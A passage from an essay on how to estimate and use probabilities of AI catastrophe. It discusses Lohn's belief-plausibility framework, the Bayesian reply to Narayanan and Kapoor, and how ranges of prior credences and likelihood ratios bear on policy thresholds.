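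One probability can therefore describe very different states of mind. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% may have strong evidence on both sides and no ignorance (0.25, 0.75, 0), or almost no evidence at all (0.001, 0.003, 0.996). Lohn applies this to the 2023 debate between sceptics and concerned participants, whose estimates differed by a factor of about 250. Both groups may have had the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, while the sceptics thought they had far more evidence against it. The participants' written arguments suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for catastrophe, but nobody asked them to assess the evidence for and against it separately.

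This distinction helps show what kind of evidence a faster trend provides. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts at (0.05, 0.45, 0.50), and that part of their evidence against catastrophe was an expectation that AI progress would stall. A shorter doubling time weakens that evidence but adds none that AI will turn on people, so they move to (0.05, 0.35, 0.60). Their Belief stays at 5%, Plausibility rises from 55% to 65%, and the probability rises from 10% to 12.5%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. The probability alone doesn't show that the increase came from weaker evidence against catastrophe rather than new direct evidence for it.

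Combining opinions is still a problem in Lohn's approach. In his example, one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If the rest of each expert's view is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If the rest is evidence against catastrophe, one common rule gives 4.2%, the same result as multiplying the odds. With Robins's two figures, these assumptions give 43% and 0.6%. Lohn admits that the rules can give strange and varied results, and that experts would still be putting numbers on things they can't know. He proposes only that policymakers keep asking for the probability, and also ask how strong the evidence is for and against catastrophe.

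### The Bayesian reply

Shapira answered Narayanan and Kapoor in a 2024 episode of his podcast Doom Debates, *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??*, and accused them of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning. The accusation is unfair because they accept subjective probabilities in principle and ask what justifies particular ones.

A better reply is that people who decline to give a number still rely on one. Suppose a safety measure costs 1 unit and would prevent a catastrophe that costs 50. The measure is worthwhile if the risk is above 2%, so a government that rejects it as too expensive acts as though the risk were lower. Narayanan and Kapoor make such a judgement themselves when they say restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A commenter on their essay asked how they could be confident of that if forecasts in this area are so unreliable. Their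 argument about legitimacy still holds, because a government, unlike a private person, owes the public an explanation. But the argument also applies to decisions to do nothing.

Bayesians can also admit ignorance by using a range. Someone who can't choose between starting credences of 1% and 20% can update every value in that range, and can use a range of likelihood ratios if the ratio is uncertain too. The starting credences and ratios below are illustrative.

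| Credence before | Ratio 1 | Ratio 1.2 | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 5.9% | 7.3% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 11.8% | 14.3% | 18.2% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 23.1% | 27.3% | 33.3% |

The results run from 1% to 33%, so the evidence has not narrowed the range. No credence in the table falls, and every one rises if the ratio is above 1. A person can therefore be fairly sure that faster progress should raise their estimate but have almost no idea what that estimate should be. Most of the spread comes from the starting credences, which no measurement of speed can narrow. Someone who takes seriously the argument that early AI is safer will also be unsure whether to raise or lower their estimate, because their range of ratios extends below 1.

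Knowing only the direction of an update is enough for some decisions but not others. If someone would support a burdensome restriction only above a 10% risk, a likelihood ratio of 1.2 changes their decision only if their initial estimate was between about 8.5% and 10%. With a ratio of 2, the range is 5.3% to 10%. Support for other measures does not depend on a threshold. Robins told Shapira in 2025 that he would support largely the same policies at 1%, 5% or 15%, including public funding for safety research and better security at AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject estimates like his, also want policies that make sense across a range of risk levels and do some good even if the risk is negligible.
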